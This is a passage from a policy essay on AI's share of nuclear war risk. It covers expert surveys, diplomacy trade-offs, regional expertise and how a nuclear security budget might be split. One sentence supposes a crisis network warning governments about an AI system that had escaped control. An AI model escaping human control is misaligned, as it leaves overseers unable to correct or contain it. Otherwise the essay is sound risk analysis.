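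That gap is a reason to put more AI engineers in nuclear agencies, share incident reports and run joint tests, but not to merge the two fields. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than the boundary between them. Many nuclear systems are classified or cut off from outside networks, so the federation thinks governments may need new ways for AI developers and nuclear operators to work together securely.

AI researchers can also learn from nuclear history, within limits. In a paper for the same meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment recommended adapting the American program that vets people who work with nuclear weapons, since the people who run powerful AI systems will need to be reliable too. He doubted that nuclear inspections would transfer to AI as easily. Inspectors know roughly how much uranium or plutonium a bomb requires, but nobody can say how much computing power makes an AI system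 dangerous, because data and training methods also matter.

Diplomacy is a second reason for cooperation. Perry World House expects talks to start more easily with AI than with nuclear arsenals. It thinks AI's commercial origins might help, because companies publish some of their testing standards, and negotiators can cite a public standard more easily than a secret weapons program.

But a government might agree to a modest AI measure as a substitute for harder talks on warheads and missiles. If the measure lowers the risk of nuclear war by 2% and an arms agreement would lower it by 20%, the measure does more harm than good once it makes that agreement more than ten percentage points less likely. An AI measure that builds enough trust to make the arms agreement more likely would reduce the risk further.

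Rivalry between Washington and Beijing adds to both AI and nuclear risk by encouraging each government to rush AI and expand its forces, so easing it would help reduce both risks. The proposed crisis network would also include non-nuclear states and carry messages about other emergencies. A government could use it to deny sabotaging a rival's training run, or to warn others about an AI system that had escaped control.

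### What nuclear work could lose

Most nuclear danger comes from sources other than AI. If AI's gross share is 22%, removing every harmful effect of future AI would leave 78% of the risk. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Kimball starts with tensions between nuclear states, a new arms race, the end of New START and nuclear threats against non-nuclear countries. He then describes AI as making these problems worse, whereas a program that started with AI would reverse that order.

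In the 2024 survey, the 25 experts who considered a new agreement like New START between the United States and Russia expected it to cut the risk of catastrophe by a median of 20%, as much as the AI policy. The ten who considered regular high-level nuclear talks between the United States and China expected a cut of 25%, and gave the talks a 45% chance of happening, or 55% with extra funding. These groups are too small for precise comparisons, but their answers give no reason to think that AI has made ordinary diplomacy a poor investment.

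Another worry is that AI draws attention to speculative threats. This criticism is fair for work on machines that launch missiles by themselves, which probably account for little of the risk, but weaker for work on false intelligence, since a chatbot's error has already sent American forces after a Chinese ship. The federation proposes specifying which system does which job, and what the humans around it still decide, instead of discussing "AI and nuclear" as a single problem.

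The loss of regional expertise may be the most lasting harm. An organization can hire a software tester within months, but someone who can read Chinese military journals or explain how Pakistan's generals make decisions needs years of training. The survey's participants spread the risk fairly evenly across five rivalries, four of which do not involve China. Such expertise is already scarce in the research. Williams and colleagues recruited very few people from Eastern Europe or East Asia and offered the survey only in English.

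AI specialists need this expertise too. For example, to judge whether American AI has affected China's arsenal, they mainly need to understand how Chinese officials see the United States, and knowing how neural networks work does little to help with that.

The harm to other nuclear research depends on where the new money comes from. If a donor concerned about AI would never have paid for research on South Asia, its grants expand the nuclear field. But the field has few researchers, and they may move from regional work to AI projects to get those grants. Donors could guard against this simply by paying for regional specialists within their AI projects.

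### How AI's share would change the division of effort

Nuclear security work falls roughly into general measures that help whatever starts a war, AI measures that address only the dangers AI adds, and measures against other causes, such as a particular border dispute. Suppose doubling the spending on any of these always prevents the same fraction of the risk it addresses. The best budget then funds each in proportion to the risk it addresses. General measures address all of the risk, AI measures address a share *s*, and measures against other causes address 1 − *s*. These shares add up to 2, so general measures get half the budget, AI measures get *s*/2, and measures against other causes get (1 − *s*)/2.

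| AI's gross share | General measures | AI measures | Measures against other causes | AI measures, if twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 45% | 10% |
| 22% | 50% | 11% | 39% | 20% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| 70% | 50% | 35% | 15% | 52% |

The last column assumes that each dollar spent on AI measures prevents twice as large a fraction of the risk it addresses, perhaps because few people have worked on these measures and the easiest improvements remain. Nobody has measured this advantage, which matters about as much as the difference between a 22% share and a 40% share.

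If AI accounts for 10% of nuclear war risk, a nuclear organization needs a few people who understand AI, and its fail-safe reviews should cover AI because adding it costs little. At 40%, the organization needs a substantial AI program but should still spend more on older causes. At 70%, it should spend more than twice as much on AI measures as on older causes, and the pace of AI development becomes a central question for nuclear policy. In all three cases, half of the budget still goes to hotlines, survivable forces and longer decision times.

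The Rome signatories propose a general slowdown of AI. This would also delay better warning and verification, so its effect on nuclear risk depends on the net share, about 16%. Testing warning software can remove a danger without giving up AI's benefits, so its potential depends on the gross share. If the net share were zero, a slowdown would not reduce nuclear risk on average, but testing the software would still help.

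For a foundation that starts from AI risk, nuclear war is a secondary part of the problem. On the superforecasters' figures from the 2022 tournament, AI adds about 0.6 percentage points to the chance that nuclear war kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with a 2.13% chance that AI itself kills that many. Combining the nuclear experts' forecast with the AI experts' gives 1.3 points compared with 12%. The added nuclear risk is between about a ninth and just over a quarter of the direct risk from AI. That justifies some nuclear grants, especially for measures that also help with other AI emergencies, but it doesn't justify making nuclear security the foundation's main work.
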